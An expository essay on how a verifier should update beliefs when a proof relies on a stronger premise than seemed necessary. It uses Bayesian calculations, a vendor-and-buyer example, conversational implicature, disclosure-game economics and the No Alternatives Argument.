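# What a Needlessly Strong Premise Reveals About the Weaker Premises a Prover Tried

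## What is the inference, and what does it take for granted?

A valid proof shows that its conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true, so a reader who has checked the proof still has to decide how far to believe them. The reader can also consider which premise the prover chose. If a proof assumes far more than it seems to need to, the reader may suspect that the prover tried to prove the conclusion from a weaker premise and failed. Logicians, philosophers of language, economists and lawyers have studied parts of this inference, mostly under other names.

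Suppose a vendor sells a control system that must answer every request before a deadline. To convince a buyer of C, that the system will miss no deadline next month, the vendor supplies a proof. The buyer's engineers check it and find no error. The proof assumes S, that no two requests arrive within a second of each other. The buyer would have found it much easier to accept W, that at most ten requests arrive per second. S implies W, but W allows bursts that S excludes.

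The vendor here is the prover, the person or system that presents a proof and wants its conclusion accepted. The buyer is the verifier, who can check the proof but could not have produced it, and who must decide what to believe. A premise (or assumption) is a statement that the proof assumes and does not prove. A premise yields a conclusion if a valid proof leads from the one to the other, whether or not anyone has found that proof. In these terms the argument runs:

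1. The prover wants the verifier to believe C.
2. W is easier to believe than S, so a proof from W would do more to convince the verifier.
3. A capable prover who had a proof from W would therefore have presented it.
4. This prover presented a proof from S.
5. So the prover probably has no proof from W and, since W was an obvious thing to try, probably tried it and failed.

The verifier sees only that the proof starts from S. Everything else in the inference rests on assumptions about the prover's motives and skill, and about whether the prover knows what the verifier finds believable. A prover may also choose a strong premise for innocent reasons, such as making the proof shorter.

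### What a valid proof is worth

Suppose the verifier has checked that S yields C. Then no possible situation makes S true and C false, so the verifier must give "S and not C" probability zero, and P(S) = P(S and C). But P(C) = P(S and C) + P(not-S and C), and the last term cannot be negative. Hence P(C) ≥ P(S). Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, gives this proof in a footnote and then extends the result to arguments with several premises, where the uncertainty of the conclusion (one minus its probability) cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Edgington credits Ernest Adams with first seeing the importance of this result. Two premises at 99% each guarantee a conclusion at 98% or better, but a million premises of the form "this lottery ticket will not win" guarantee nothing. The vendor's proof surely has other premises (the processor runs at its rated speed,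 the code matches the model), but it is simplest to treat those as settled and consider only S.

Say the buyer gives S a probability of 0.3 and W a probability of 0.8. The vendor's proof guarantees that C is at least 0.3 probable. A proof from W would have guaranteed 0.8. Both figures are floors, and C may well be more probable than either. Where S is false, however, the proof gives no help, and the buyer falls back on whatever else there is to know about the system:

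P(C) = 0.3 + 0.7 × P(C given not-S).

To reach 0.8 this way, the buyer must already be about 71% sure that the system copes when requests do arrive close together, which is a lot of confidence to need beforehand when the proof was supposed to settle the matter.

The inequality also limits how probable S can be. Suppose a buyer has good grounds, perhaps the failure records of similar systems, for thinking C only 0.2 probable. Once the proof checks out, the buyer cannot also keep S at 0.3, and lowering S may be more sensible than raising C.

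A proof of C from S establishes a theorem, the conditional "if S, then C", and each further assumption weakens such a theorem. *Assumptions weaken properties* (Computer Things, 2026), a newsletter piece about software, gives the example of a parser verified only on plain ASCII text, whose guarantee is weaker than that of a parser verified on all of Unicode. Likewise, if W yields C then so does S, because S entails W, but C may follow from S without following from W. The theorem with the stronger premise is therefore the weaker one. The piece adds that checking an assumption is a separate job from checking the code given the assumption, and raises the question of whether it is generally harder. For the buyer it plainly is, because the engineers can check every line of the proof, but reading the proof can't show whether S, a claim about next month's traffic, is true.

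### Strength and credibility

Philosophers usually call one claim logically stronger than another when the first implies the second but the second does not imply the first (Heck, 2011). S is stronger than W in this sense. Heck added that weak premises are good to have because they take less argument to establish.

A premise's credibility, as distinct from its strength, is the probability the verifier gives it. Since S entails W, the bound from the previous section applies with W in place of C, so P(W) ≥ P(S) whatever else the verifier thinks. The two probabilities can be equal. If the buyer knows that every request comes from a single sensor that fires once a minute, S is practically certain, so a proof from W would add nothing and the vendor's choice of S needs no explanation.

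Many pairs of premises can't be ranked by strength. "At most ten requests arrive per second" and "every request takes under five milliseconds to serve" are incomparable, since either could be true without the other. A verifier may still find one far more credible, and a prover who wants to be believed should care about credibility rather than strength. But which of two incomparable premises is easier to believe depends on the verifier's opinions, which the prover may have misjudged. Comparing strength avoids this problem when S entails W, because no consistent verifier can then find S easier to believe than W.

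### Why the weakest premise is useless

We can't require an honest prover to use the weakest premise sufficient for a conclusion C, because that premise is C itself. Anything that yields C entails C, and so is at least as strong. If both sides also accept some background facts B, such as the hardware's specification, then the weakest further premise is "if B, then C", because any premise that yields C in combination with B entails that conditional.

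In *A note on implicit premisses*, Hitchcock points out this mistake in the work of Geoffrey Goddu, another theorist of argument. Goddu had written that the weakest premise that would take us from "all monkeys are primates" to "all monkeys are mammals" is "all primates are mammals". Hitchcock answered that "either not all monkeys are primates or all monkeys are mammals" also works and is weaker. To prove that it is weaker, Hitchcock imagined a world containing Monk, a monkey who is not a primate, and Prim, a primate who is not a mammal. The either-or statement is true in that world, but "all primates are mammals" is false.

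The either-or premise would persuade nobody, because for a verifier who is certain of B, "if B, then C" is exactly as probable as C. The proof therefore gives the verifier no new reason to believe C. There are also endless half-trivial premises, such as "Either S holds, or C holds and it snows on the tenth," which is weaker than S and still yields C. Practically every proof could have used some weaker premise, so the mere fact that one would have sufficed is not evidence of anything.

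The comparison must therefore be limited to premises that the verifier can judge independently of C. W qualifies because the buyer can look at traffic logs, or ask the people who send the requests, without having any view about deadlines. Hitchcock reached the related conclusion that when skilled analysts supply the missing premise of an everyday argument, they choose a general rule that would license the step, and hardly ever the weakest statement that makes it valid.

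Computer science has an exact version of the weakest premise. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, defined the weakest precondition of a program for a desired result as the condition on the starting state that is both necessary and sufficient for the program to finish with that result. (Tony Hoare's earlier method used conditions that were merely sufficient.) Let the program be the single instruction m := x, which copies x into m, and let the desired result be that m is the larger of x and y. Spelled out, the result is that m equals x or y, that m ≥ x, and that m ≥ y. Putting x for m gives

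(x = x or x = y) and x ≥ x and x ≥ y,

which simplifies to x ≥ y. A programmer who proved the instruction correct on the assumption that x exceeds y by at least seven would have made no mistake, and any reader could work out how much of the assumption was unnecessary.

Strictly, x ≥ y is equivalent to "running m := x will produce the larger number", so it too is the conclusion under another name. It is still useful because one can check it by comparing two numbers before the program runs. When Dijkstra derived a program for the greatest common divisor (gcd) of two numbers X and Y, the method called for a guard, a test that decides whether a step may run, and the calculation produced a condition containing gcd(X, Y). Dijkstra wrote that the guard should not contain that computation, "for that was the whole problem!" He then chose the step x := x − y, which leaves the gcd unchanged, so the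 gcd drops out of the condition and the guard becomes x > y. Whether a verifier can judge a premise independently of the conclusion therefore depends on what the verifier can find out and how, not on logical content alone, and a verifier who saw all logical consequences at once would not need proofs.

Engineers have applied the same idea to systems much like the vendor's. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, by Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, describes how developers typically check a component. They start with an environment that is free to do anything. If the checker finds a failure that would be unrealistic in the actual system, they make several attempts at an assumption strong enough to exclude it. They reach their final assumption after trying weaker ones that did not suffice, as the inference supposes the vendor did. Giannakopoulou and colleagues built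 a tool that automates this search, and tried it on part of the software of an experimental Mars rover. The tool reports that the component behaves correctly in every environment or in none, or else computes the weakest assumption about the environment under which it does. For a component that takes a lock before it updates a shared variable, the computed assumption is that everything else must take the lock too. A buyer who could run such a tool on the vendor's system would learn directly whether W is enough, so the inference is for cases where nobody has done that computation.

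### Why the choice of premise is informative

People draw this kind of inference in conversation all the time. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed a maxim of quantity, which tells speakers to be as informative as the exchange requires. Suppose two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less informative than the questioner needs, and the natural explanation is that the speaker does not know the town. Similarly, because a stronger premise makes a weaker theorem, a vendor who offers "if S, then C" where the buyer needed "if W, then C" has told the buyer less than the buyer wanted, and the buyer asks why.

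Reluctance is another possible answer, besides ignorance. In another of Grice's examples, a teacher recommends a pupil for a philosophy job by praising only the pupil's English and attendance. The teacher knows more but is reluctant to write it down. A vendor who had seen a burst of eight requests bring the system down would likewise know something they were reluctant to write down.

Grice's account assumes that speakers cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* collects objections to this, including that conversations often take place between adversaries. An interrogator, for example, would be foolish to assume that a prisoner is trying to help. Vendors and buyers are partly adversaries too, but the objection is weaker here because the inference requires only that the vendor wants to be believed. A selfish vendor has as much reason as a helpful one to offer the most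 convincing proof available.

The verifier should therefore reason from the fact that this prover, choosing in this way, presented a proof from S, and not just from the fact that S yields C. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay in the online collection about reasoning Read the Sequences, illustrates the difference with a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, each equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker picked those three flips before looking, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

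The verifier must also be able to name the missing premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a speaker who says "some athletes smoke" often conveys that not all do, but does not convey the denial of "13% of all athletes smoke", although that statement is also more informative and also went unsaid. Theorists still have no agreed account of the difference. In a proof, a premise is conspicuously strong only when the verifier can identify a particular weaker one that is noticeably more credible, can be judged apart from C, and would naturally have occurred to a prover. "At most ten requests per second" qualifies, since engineers ordinarily state load as a rate. "At most ten per second, except on the third Tuesday" is weaker still, but nobody should infer anything from its absence. A buyer who merely feels that S is a lot to assume has already counted that doubt in the figure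 of 0.3, and would count it twice by also treating it as a sign of failure.

### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

A verifier who finds the premise S conspicuously strong may conclude that the prover tried a weaker premise W and failed, that W does not yield the conclusion C, or that C is less probable. These are different claims, and inferring one from another is uncertain.

A prover's failed search for a proof of C from W is evidence that W does not yield C only to the extent that the prover would have found a proof if one existed. A prover who never tried W has learned nothing about it. John Stuart Mill described the corresponding condition for ordinary speech in 1865, in a passage Geurts quotes in *Quantity Implicatures*. If I tell you that I saw some of your children today, you may infer that I did not see them all, but only if you presuppose that I must have known whether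 the ones I saw were all of them. That is often a fair presupposition about children, but the corresponding one about proofs often is not, because people can search competently for a long time without finding a proof that exists.

Suppose, though, that W really does not yield C. Then there is at least one possible pattern of traffic, never above ten requests per second, under which the system misses a deadline. C may be true all the same, since that pattern may not occur next month. With the buyer's figures, W holds without S in half of all cases (0.8 minus 0.3), and so

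P(C) = 0.3 + 0.5a + 0.2b,

where a is the chance that the system copes if W holds and S does not, and b is the chance that it copes if even W fails. If W yields C, then a = 1. If it does not, a might be 0.99, because only some freakish sequence of requests causes trouble, or 0.2, because ordinary bursts do. Taking b as 0.5, P(C) is 0.9 when W yields C, 0.895 with the freakish sequence and 0.5 with the ordinary bursts. In none of these cases does it fall below the 0.3 that the proof from S secured.

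The strong premise makes C less probable than it would be if the buyer had learned only that S yields C, with no clue to how the vendor chose S. But C need not be less probable than it was before the vendor produced any proof, because a valid proof from S is itself evidence for C. Which effect is larger depends on how likely W initially was to yield C, and on how likely this vendor was to find the proof and show it.

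## How large should the update be?

When the buyer sees that the vendor's proof uses S, though W would have been more convincing, the buyer should lower the probability that W yields C. The size of the drop depends on d, the probability the buyer gave to "W yields C" before seeing which premise the proof uses, and on q, the chance that the vendor would have presented a proof from W if W does yield C. To present that proof, the vendor must try W (chance t), find the proof having tried (chance f) and present it having found it (chance p), so q = t × f × p.

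Assume that the vendor always has a proof from S, and shows it whenever it does not show one from W. If W does not yield C, there is no proof from W to show, and the buyer sees S for certain. If W does yield C, the buyer sees S with probability 1 − q. The total probability of seeing S is then (1 − d) + d(1 − q), or 1 − dq, and the part of it in which W yields C is d(1 − q). Bayes' theorem divides the part by the total:

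P(W yields C | S shown) = d(1 − q) / (1 − dq).

Seeing S multiplies the odds that W yields C by 1 − q. Equivalently, S is 1/(1 − q) times as likely to appear if W does not yield C as if it does, a figure statisticians call the likelihood ratio. This ratio would stay the same if vendors without a proof from W sometimes offered nothing, provided they did so equally often whether or not W yields C, because the extra factor would cancel.

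Let d = 0.6, t = 0.9, f = 0.8 and p = 0.9. Then q = 0.648, the likelihood ratio is about 2.8, and the probability that W yields C falls from 0.60 to 0.346. With q = 0.1 it would fall only to 0.574, and with q = 0.99 it would fall to 0.015. Since q is the product of t, f and p, it is small if any one of them is small. If a vendor had only a one-in-ten chance of thinking of W, the buyer learns almost nothing from being presented with S, even if the vendor is brilliant and eager.

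### What probably happened

Among 10,000 vendors like this one, each with a valid proof from S, W yields C for 6,000. Of those, 5,400 try W, 4,320 find a proof and 3,888 present it, which leaves 2,112 who present S. The other 4,000 vendors can only present S. The buyer is therefore dealing with one of 6,112 vendors, and W yields C for 2,112 of them, or 34.6%.

The same count shows why each of these vendors presented S, if we assume that vendors try W equally often whether or not it yields C:

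| What the vendor did | W yields C | W does not yield C | Share of vendors showing S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried W and failed | 1,080 | 3,600 | 76.6% |
| Never tried W | 600 | 400 | 16.4% |
| Found a proof from W but withheld it | 432 | 0 | 7.1% |

With these numbers, "probably tried it and failed" is therefore right, with a probability of about three in four. But the probability that W yields C differs greatly among the three histories. If the buyer learned that the vendor had tried and failed, it would be 1,080 out of 4,680, or 0.23. If the vendor had never tried, it would stay at 0.6. If the vendor had found a proof and kept it back, W would certainly yield C. The average of these three probabilities, weighted by how probable each history is, is 0.346.

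The equal-trying assumption may be wrong. An experienced vendor might sense that the system cannot cope with ten requests a second and so not look for a proof, in which case "never tried" would also be evidence that the system cannot cope. The update formula does not depend on this assumption, because t is defined as the chance of trying when W does yield C. The formula does assume that p is fixed, but a vendor who foresaw the buyer's reasoning might change what it presents.

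### From the premise to the conclusion

The buyer wants to know about deadlines, and cares about W only as a means to that. On the buyer's earlier figures,

P(C) = 0.3 + 0.5a + 0.2b,

where a and b are the chances that the system copes when W holds without S and when even W fails. Let b be 0.2 this time, and let a be 0.4 if W does not yield C and 1 if it does. Then P(C) is 0.84 if W yields C and 0.54 if it does not. Before looking at the premise, the buyer mixes these in the proportions 0.6 and 0.4 and gets 0.72. After seeing S, the proportions are 0.346 and 0.654, and P(C) is 0.644.

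So the probability that W yields C has dropped by about 25 percentage points, and the probability of C by fewer than 8. The second drop always equals the first multiplied by the gap between the two values of P(C), here 0.84 − 0.54 = 0.30. That gap is the chance that W holds without S (0.5) times the chance that the system then fails (1 − a). In the earlier case of the freakish sequence of requests, where a is 0.99, the gap shrinks to 0.005. The buyer can then be nearly certain that the vendor tried W and failed, yet have almost no reason to think C less likely. A buyer who had given S a probability of 0.75 would also have little to worry about, since W would hold without S in only one month in twenty.

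This calculation leaves P(S) and P(W) unchanged, which is reasonable if the vendor knows the system but has no special knowledge of next month's traffic. It also assumes that, once the buyer knows whether W yields C, the vendor's choice of premise gives no further evidence about deadlines. That assumption might not hold if the vendor had seen the system fail in a trial run.

### The average over both messages

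In 1631 Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their accusers reasoned. If the woman had led an evil life, she was guilty. If she had led a good one, that proved her guilt too, because witches take care to appear virtuous. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, used Spee's account to introduce a rule that forbids such reasoning: the probabilities one might end up with, averaged according to how likely each outcome is, must equal the probability one started with. The proof only splits H into two parts and rewrites each as a product:

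P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not-E) P(not-E).

In the buyer's case, a proof from W had probability dq = 0.3888 and would have raised P(C) to 0.84, while a proof from S had probability 0.6112 and lowers P(C) to 0.644. The average weighted by these probabilities, 0.3888 × 0.84 + 0.6112 × 0.644, is about 0.72, which is the prior. A buyer who lowers P(C) after seeing S, but would not have raised it after seeing W because W is the least a vendor could do, makes the same mistake as the accusers.

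The rule also determines how far the buyer's confidence should fall on seeing S. If m is the probability the buyer gave to seeing W, the fall equals the rise that W would have produced, multiplied by m/(1 − m). Here that is 0.12 × 0.636, or 0.076. The fall should be close to zero if the buyer hardly expected a proof from W, and nine times the rise if the buyer gave it a 90% chance.

A LessWrong post from December 2024, *updating on bad arguments*, applies the same theorem to debates. Its example starts with a probability of 0.1 that the last common ancestor of octopus and cuttlefish was intelligent. A clever friend thinks it was and seems fairly likely to have a good argument, but the argument turns out to be worthless. The post shows that the probability should then fall below 0.1, since a good argument would have raised it. Many people would instead stay at 0.1, on the grounds that someone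 can offer a bad argument for anything, even the truth. The post says the fall is proportional to how likely a good argument had seemed, which is nearly right when that likelihood is small. The exact multiplier is m/(1 − m), which grows much faster as m approaches 1.

### Which starting point?

A reader of the post asked whether 0.1 was the probability before or after learning that Richard disagreed. The post's author replied that Richard's disagreement should first raise the probability and the poor argument should then lower it. The author thought the probability would still end up below 0.1 for someone who already knew that smart people disagreed. The order matters more with a valid proof, because even a disappointing proof establishes something.

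In setting the baseline of 0.72, the buyer already assumed that S yields C, which the buyer did not know before hearing from the vendor. Suppose the buyer had earlier thought there was a one-half probability that S yields C, and that otherwise the system would get through only half of the months in which requests are well spaced. If S does not yield C, P(C) is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.39. Averaging 0.39 with 0.72 gives 0.555, the buyer's probability for C before any proof arrived.

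The proof from S shows that S yields C, which raises the buyer's probability from 0.555 to 0.72. It also reveals that the vendor did not use W, which lowers that probability to 0.644, still above the starting point.

A correct proof of C from S can also, on balance, lower the buyer's probability for C. With q = 0.99 it would fall from 0.555 to 0.544, and with the other figures unchanged, the net effect becomes negative when q exceeds about 0.965. *Biased information as anti-information*, an essay on gwern.net, describes the same reversal in a statistical model of persuasion. The model treats arguments as random draws from a normal distribution whose mean the listener is trying to estimate. Ordinarily a draw above the current estimate raises it and a draw below lowers it. Once the listener allows for censored draws, a draw can move the estimate in the opposite direction, so selected data in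 favour of a belief may rationally count against it.

### When the buyer doesn't know q

No buyer could know that q is 0.648. Suppose the buyer thinks the vendor is equally likely to be weak, with q = 0.1, or excellent, with q = 0.99, regardless of whether W yields C. The chance of seeing S when W yields C is then one minus the average q, so only the average matters for a single observation. The average is 0.545, and seeing S lowers the probability that W yields C from 0.6 to 0.406.

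The overall answer is the average of the answers for a weak vendor (0.574) and an excellent one (0.015), weighted by the probability of each kind once S has appeared. A weak vendor presents S 94% of the time and an excellent one only about 41% of the time, so the appearance of S raises the probability that the vendor is weak from 0.50 to 0.70. With these weights the average is 0.406, as it should be. Taking the midpoint, 0.295, would be a mistake because it ignores this change in probability.

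People who search for wrecks face the same problem. Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, and after two years of failed searches the French accident investigators asked a team of analysts where to look next. As Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, the team represented the possible locations by 75,000 points of equal weight. For each failed search, they multiplied the weight of every point by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to one. If there were only two places, one where a search succeeds with probability q and one that nobody can search, this calculation would give the formula for d.

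Soon after the crash, aircraft and ships had searched for floating debris for almost six days and found none. The analysts thought this so unlikely, if the search had worked as they assumed, that they gave a probability of 0.7 that it had been ineffective for unknown reasons. The chance of a miss at each point was then 0.7 plus 0.3 times the chance they had calculated. Because this was at least 0.7 everywhere, the failed search could not count against any location by a ratio of more than about 1.43. The same limit would apply to a buyer who gave a probability of 0.7 that the vendor had never seriously attempted W. However skilled the vendor might be when trying, d could fall from 0.6 to no lower than 0.51.

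### Several weaker premises

W is seldom the only premise that would have been easier to believe than S. Between "no two requests within a second" and "at most ten a second" lie "at most three" and "at most six", and each premise entails the next weaker one. A vendor who could not prove C from "at most ten" would presumably have been glad to use "at most six". If C follows from "at most ten", it also follows from "at most six" and "at most three", so the vendor could have replaced S with any of three weaker premises, but if "at most three" is the weakest that works, there was only one.

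Suppose the buyer gives a probability of 0.60 to "at most ten" being the weakest premise on the ladder that is enough to yield C, 0.15 to "at most six", 0.10 to "at most three", and 0.15 to none of them being enough. Suppose also that an attempt from any premise that is enough leads to a presented proof with probability 0.648. If "at most ten" is enough and the attempts are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.352 cubed, or 0.044. If a single cause decides all three attempts, such as the vendor's method being unable to handle two requests in the queue at once, the chance is still 0.352.

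| Weakest premise that yields C | Before seeing S | After, if attempts are independent | After, if one cause settles all | After, mixing the two 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most ten a second | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| At most six a second | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| At most three a second | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| None of these, only S | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

A buyer who counts the three failures as independent will be about 65% sure that the system needs S. If the failures have a common cause, the buyer should still consider "at most ten" the most likely answer. The last column gives independence a 25% weight. Its values are close to those in the common-cause column because three failures in a row are far more likely when they share a cause.

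That weighting comes from the Flight 447 search. The analysts estimated that each of the aircraft's two underwater beacons had a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash and that the ships' sensors had a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within range. The chance of hearing at least one beacon was 0.92 if they survived or failed independently and 0.72 if they survived or failed together. Stone and colleagues gave independence a weight of 0.25, which made the overall chance 0.77, so they multiplied the weight of every location the ships had passed over by 0.23.

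Both beacons had apparently failed, and the wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, pointed out that the searchers would not have found the aircraft if they had treated the area as empty because it had already been searched. The analysts had kept some probability there, and their doubts about the beacons led them to draw a second map on the assumption that neither beacon had worked. The wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map, and the new search found it within a week. The analysts later thought they should have computed a joint distribution over the beacons' failure and the wreck's location. The buyer does this by considering together whether the vendor is weak and whether W yields C.

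Armstrong argued in *The failure of counter-arguments argument* (2013) that when knowledgeable and motivated critics repeatedly fail to refute an argument, their failure is good evidence that it is sound, and often better evidence than a layperson's own inspection. A commenter objected that if a hundred experts all make the same flawed objection, those after the first few add much less evidence. Another replied that the repetition suggests the experts have nothing better, and the first answered that they may all have seized on something obvious and looked no further. In the case of the ladder, this disagreement is about whether the vendor's attempts at "ten", "six" and "three" used different ideas. Each failure adds some evidence if they did, but three runs of one method tell the buyer little more than a single failure would.

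### Failure as evidence about the searcher

Philosophers of science have analysed a close relative of this inference. Physicists place considerable trust in some theories that no experiment can yet test, partly because long efforts have turned up no rival. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, asked whether such a failure can be evidence for a theory, meaning evidence that it fits all past and future observations. They link the two through the unknown number of rival theories that would also meet the theoretical constraints and fit the existing data, and assume the following:

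- Once we know how many rivals exist, the failure to find one tells us nothing more about the theory.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals.
- More rivals never make a failed search likelier, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
- More rivals never make it likelier that the theory at hand is right.
- For at least two possible numbers of rivals, the smaller number makes both failure and the theory's being right strictly likelier.

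Failure to find a rival therefore raises the probability of the theory. The proof compares possible numbers of rivals two at a time. For each pair, let t₁ and f₁ be the chances that the theory is right and that the search fails given the smaller number of rivals, and let t₂ and f₂ be the same chances given the larger number. Each pair contributes a positive multiple of (t₁ − t₂)(f₁ − f₂), and neither factor can be negative.

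For the vendor, the only two cases to compare are that W yields C and that it does not. The first bracket is 0.84 − 0.54 = 0.30. The second is 0.352 − 1 = −0.648, since S is less likely to appear when W yields C. The product is negative, so seeing S lowers the probability of C. Multiplying by d(1 − d) = 0.24 and dividing by 0.6112, the chance of seeing S, gives −0.076, the fall already calculated. The signs differ because having few rivals helps a theory, while a conclusion is less probable when few premises yield it.

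The theorem guarantees the direction of the change but not its size. Dawid and colleagues themselves raise the main difficulty, which is that a failed search also supports the hypothesis that the problem is too hard for the people working on it, perhaps more strongly than it supports the theory. They measure support by dividing the probability after the evidence by the probability before. For the buyer who was unsure whether the vendor was weak or excellent, the appearance of S multiplies the probability that the vendor is weak by 1.40, but multiplies the probability that the system will miss a deadline by only 1.21, from 0.28 to 0.34. By this measure, the buyer has learned more about the vendor's limits than about the deadlines.

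Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, argued that nothing in the formal argument ensures more than a negligible amount of confirmation. Dawid, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that scientists in a successful research field can plausibly hold the prior probabilities needed for a significant effect. Menon's objection also applies to the vendor's proof, where any q above zero lowers d, but a q of 0.1 lowers it by less than three percentage points. Dawid's reply applies there only if the vendor too has a record of success at this kind of proof.

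The assumption that difficulty and the number of rivals are independent is less of a problem. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (Herzberg, 2014) proves a more general version of the theorem without it. The formula for d doesn't need the assumption either, because f is the chance of finding a proof given that one exists, however hard such proofs tend to be. But a buyer who estimates f from easier problems can still get it wrong. If the system only just meets its deadlines at ten requests a second, the proof from W may have to account for every microsecond, and a vendor who routinely proves things about lightly loaded systems may well miss it.

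A searcher can also fail by never thinking of the alternative. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues that scientists are unlikely to conceive of all the plausible alternatives to the theories they accept. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2011) discusses the objection that individual scientists may fail in this way without science as a whole failing, and finds two replies to it inadequate. A single vendor has no larger community to make up for what it overlooks. This is a reason to keep t well below 1 unless W is something any engineer would think of.

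Dawid and colleagues do not count two theories as different if they differ only in a detail such as the value of a parameter. A buyer needs to be similarly careful when counting failed premises on the ladder. "At most ten a second", "at most nine" and "at most eight" are different premises, but a vendor who cannot prove C from any of them has probably run into a single obstacle. A buyer who counts each number as a separate failure can make the total as large as they like.

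Dawid and colleagues suggest basing the prior probabilities on similar theories in the same research programme, using what later experiments revealed about how many rivals those theories had. The buyer could likewise base d on how often a limit on the request rate has turned out to be enough for comparable systems. To estimate q, the buyer could collect past cases in which somebody eventually proved the result from the weaker premise, and count how often this vendor had already presented that proof. This estimate would tend to be too high, because it leaves out proofs that exist but nobody has found.

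## Would a prover who expects the inference still present the strong premise?

The update formula assumes a fixed p, the chance that a vendor who has found a proof from W presents it. But a vendor who expects the buyer to be suspicious of S has a reason to present that proof instead, and a buyer who knows this has even more reason to be suspicious of S. Economists analyse such situations as disclosure games, in which an informed party may withhold evidence but cannot fake it, and the audience draws conclusions from what is missing.

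### Which provers can imitate which

A vendor with a proof of C from W can turn it into a proof from S by adding the step "S implies W" at the beginning. A vendor with only a proof from S can't do the reverse, because that proof doesn't cover a second in which eight requests arrive. So a vendor who has a proof from W can pass for one who doesn't, but not the other way round.

Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, builds a general model on this relation. A sender's type describes the evidence the sender holds, and one type ranks above another if it can send the other's message, typically by leaving something out. For instance, a prosecutor with DNA evidence can behave like one with none. Rappoport requires that every type can send its own message, that no two different types can each imitate the other, and that if one type can imitate a second and the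 second can imitate a third, the first can also imitate the third. Premises ordered by strength meet these requirements. A vendor who can prove C from "at most ten requests a second" can imitate one who needs "at most six". If one vendor relies on "at most ten" and another on "every request takes under five milliseconds", neither can imitate the other, but both can imitate a vendor who had to assume the two premises together.

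The converted proof still contains the proof from W, and a careful reader would find it. A vendor who wants to hide that proof must either disguise it or present a separate proof that uses S throughout. The calculations here assume that every vendor has a separate proof.

### Unraveling

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explained the central result with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The seller may state the number on the label exactly, vaguely or not at all, but may not lie. If the label says "at least six", the box must hold exactly six, because a seller with more than six would have earned more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, a box without a label must be empty.

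We can also start with the fullest boxes and work down. A seller with 100 apples gains by saying so, whatever buyers infer from other labels. Once these sellers label their boxes, an unlabelled box holds at most 99 apples, so a seller with 99 also gains by saying so. This continues until only empty boxes lack a label. Economists call this unraveling. Grossman stressed that buyers can reason this way without any experience of the seller.

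Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who may report or conceal each piece of data he has about a product. A salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that makes his product look worse than the full data would. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so some products could look better than their full data warrants only if others looked worse. No product therefore looks better, and the reports conceal nothing that matters to the buyer. Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

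The argument concerns equilibria, patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently, given what the others do. In one equilibrium, the buyer ignores all reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom had to exclude this one, arguing that no sensible buyer would ignore precise information after receiving it. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to consider only a few data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A buyer who will read only one proof is in a similar position, and should expect to see the vendor's best.

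Vendors who can prove C from "at most ten" will therefore present that proof. The buyer can then infer that a vendor who presents "at most six" has no proof from "at most ten", and that a vendor who presents S has no proof from any weaker premise. This unraveling raises p to 1.

But it doesn't change t or f. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.8, a vendor has only a 0.72 chance of holding a proof from W when W yields C. Seeing S then lowers the probability that W yields C from 0.6 to 0.296, and P(C) from 0.72 to 0.629. The buyer could conclude that W does not yield C only if t and f were also 1, and P(C) would then fall to 0.54.

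Grossman assumed that sellers cannot lie, that disclosure is free, and that buyers know the seller is informed. Proofs satisfy the first assumption unusually well, because a reader can check a proof before accepting it, but the other two often fail.

### When the buyer doesn't know what the vendor has

Milgrom acknowledged that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A vendor can show that it has a proof from W by presenting it, but it has no comparable way to show that it lacks one.

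Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing future earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, analysed one reason, which is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, give the example of a seller whose quality test occasionally produces no clear result. The seller announces the result if quality is high and stays silent if it is low, and buyers can't tell a seller hiding low quality from one whose test was inconclusive. Hummel and colleagues prove that full revelation is never an equilibrium when the audience is unsure what the sender knows.

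Bad news for the vendor would be a counterexample, a pattern of traffic that satisfies W but makes the system miss a deadline. Suppose each vendor has a 0.72 chance of settling whether W yields C, by proof or counterexample, and otherwise learns nothing. Among 10,000 vendors, 4,320 find a proof and present it, 2,880 find a counterexample, and 2,800 learn nothing. The 5,680 without a proof all present S.

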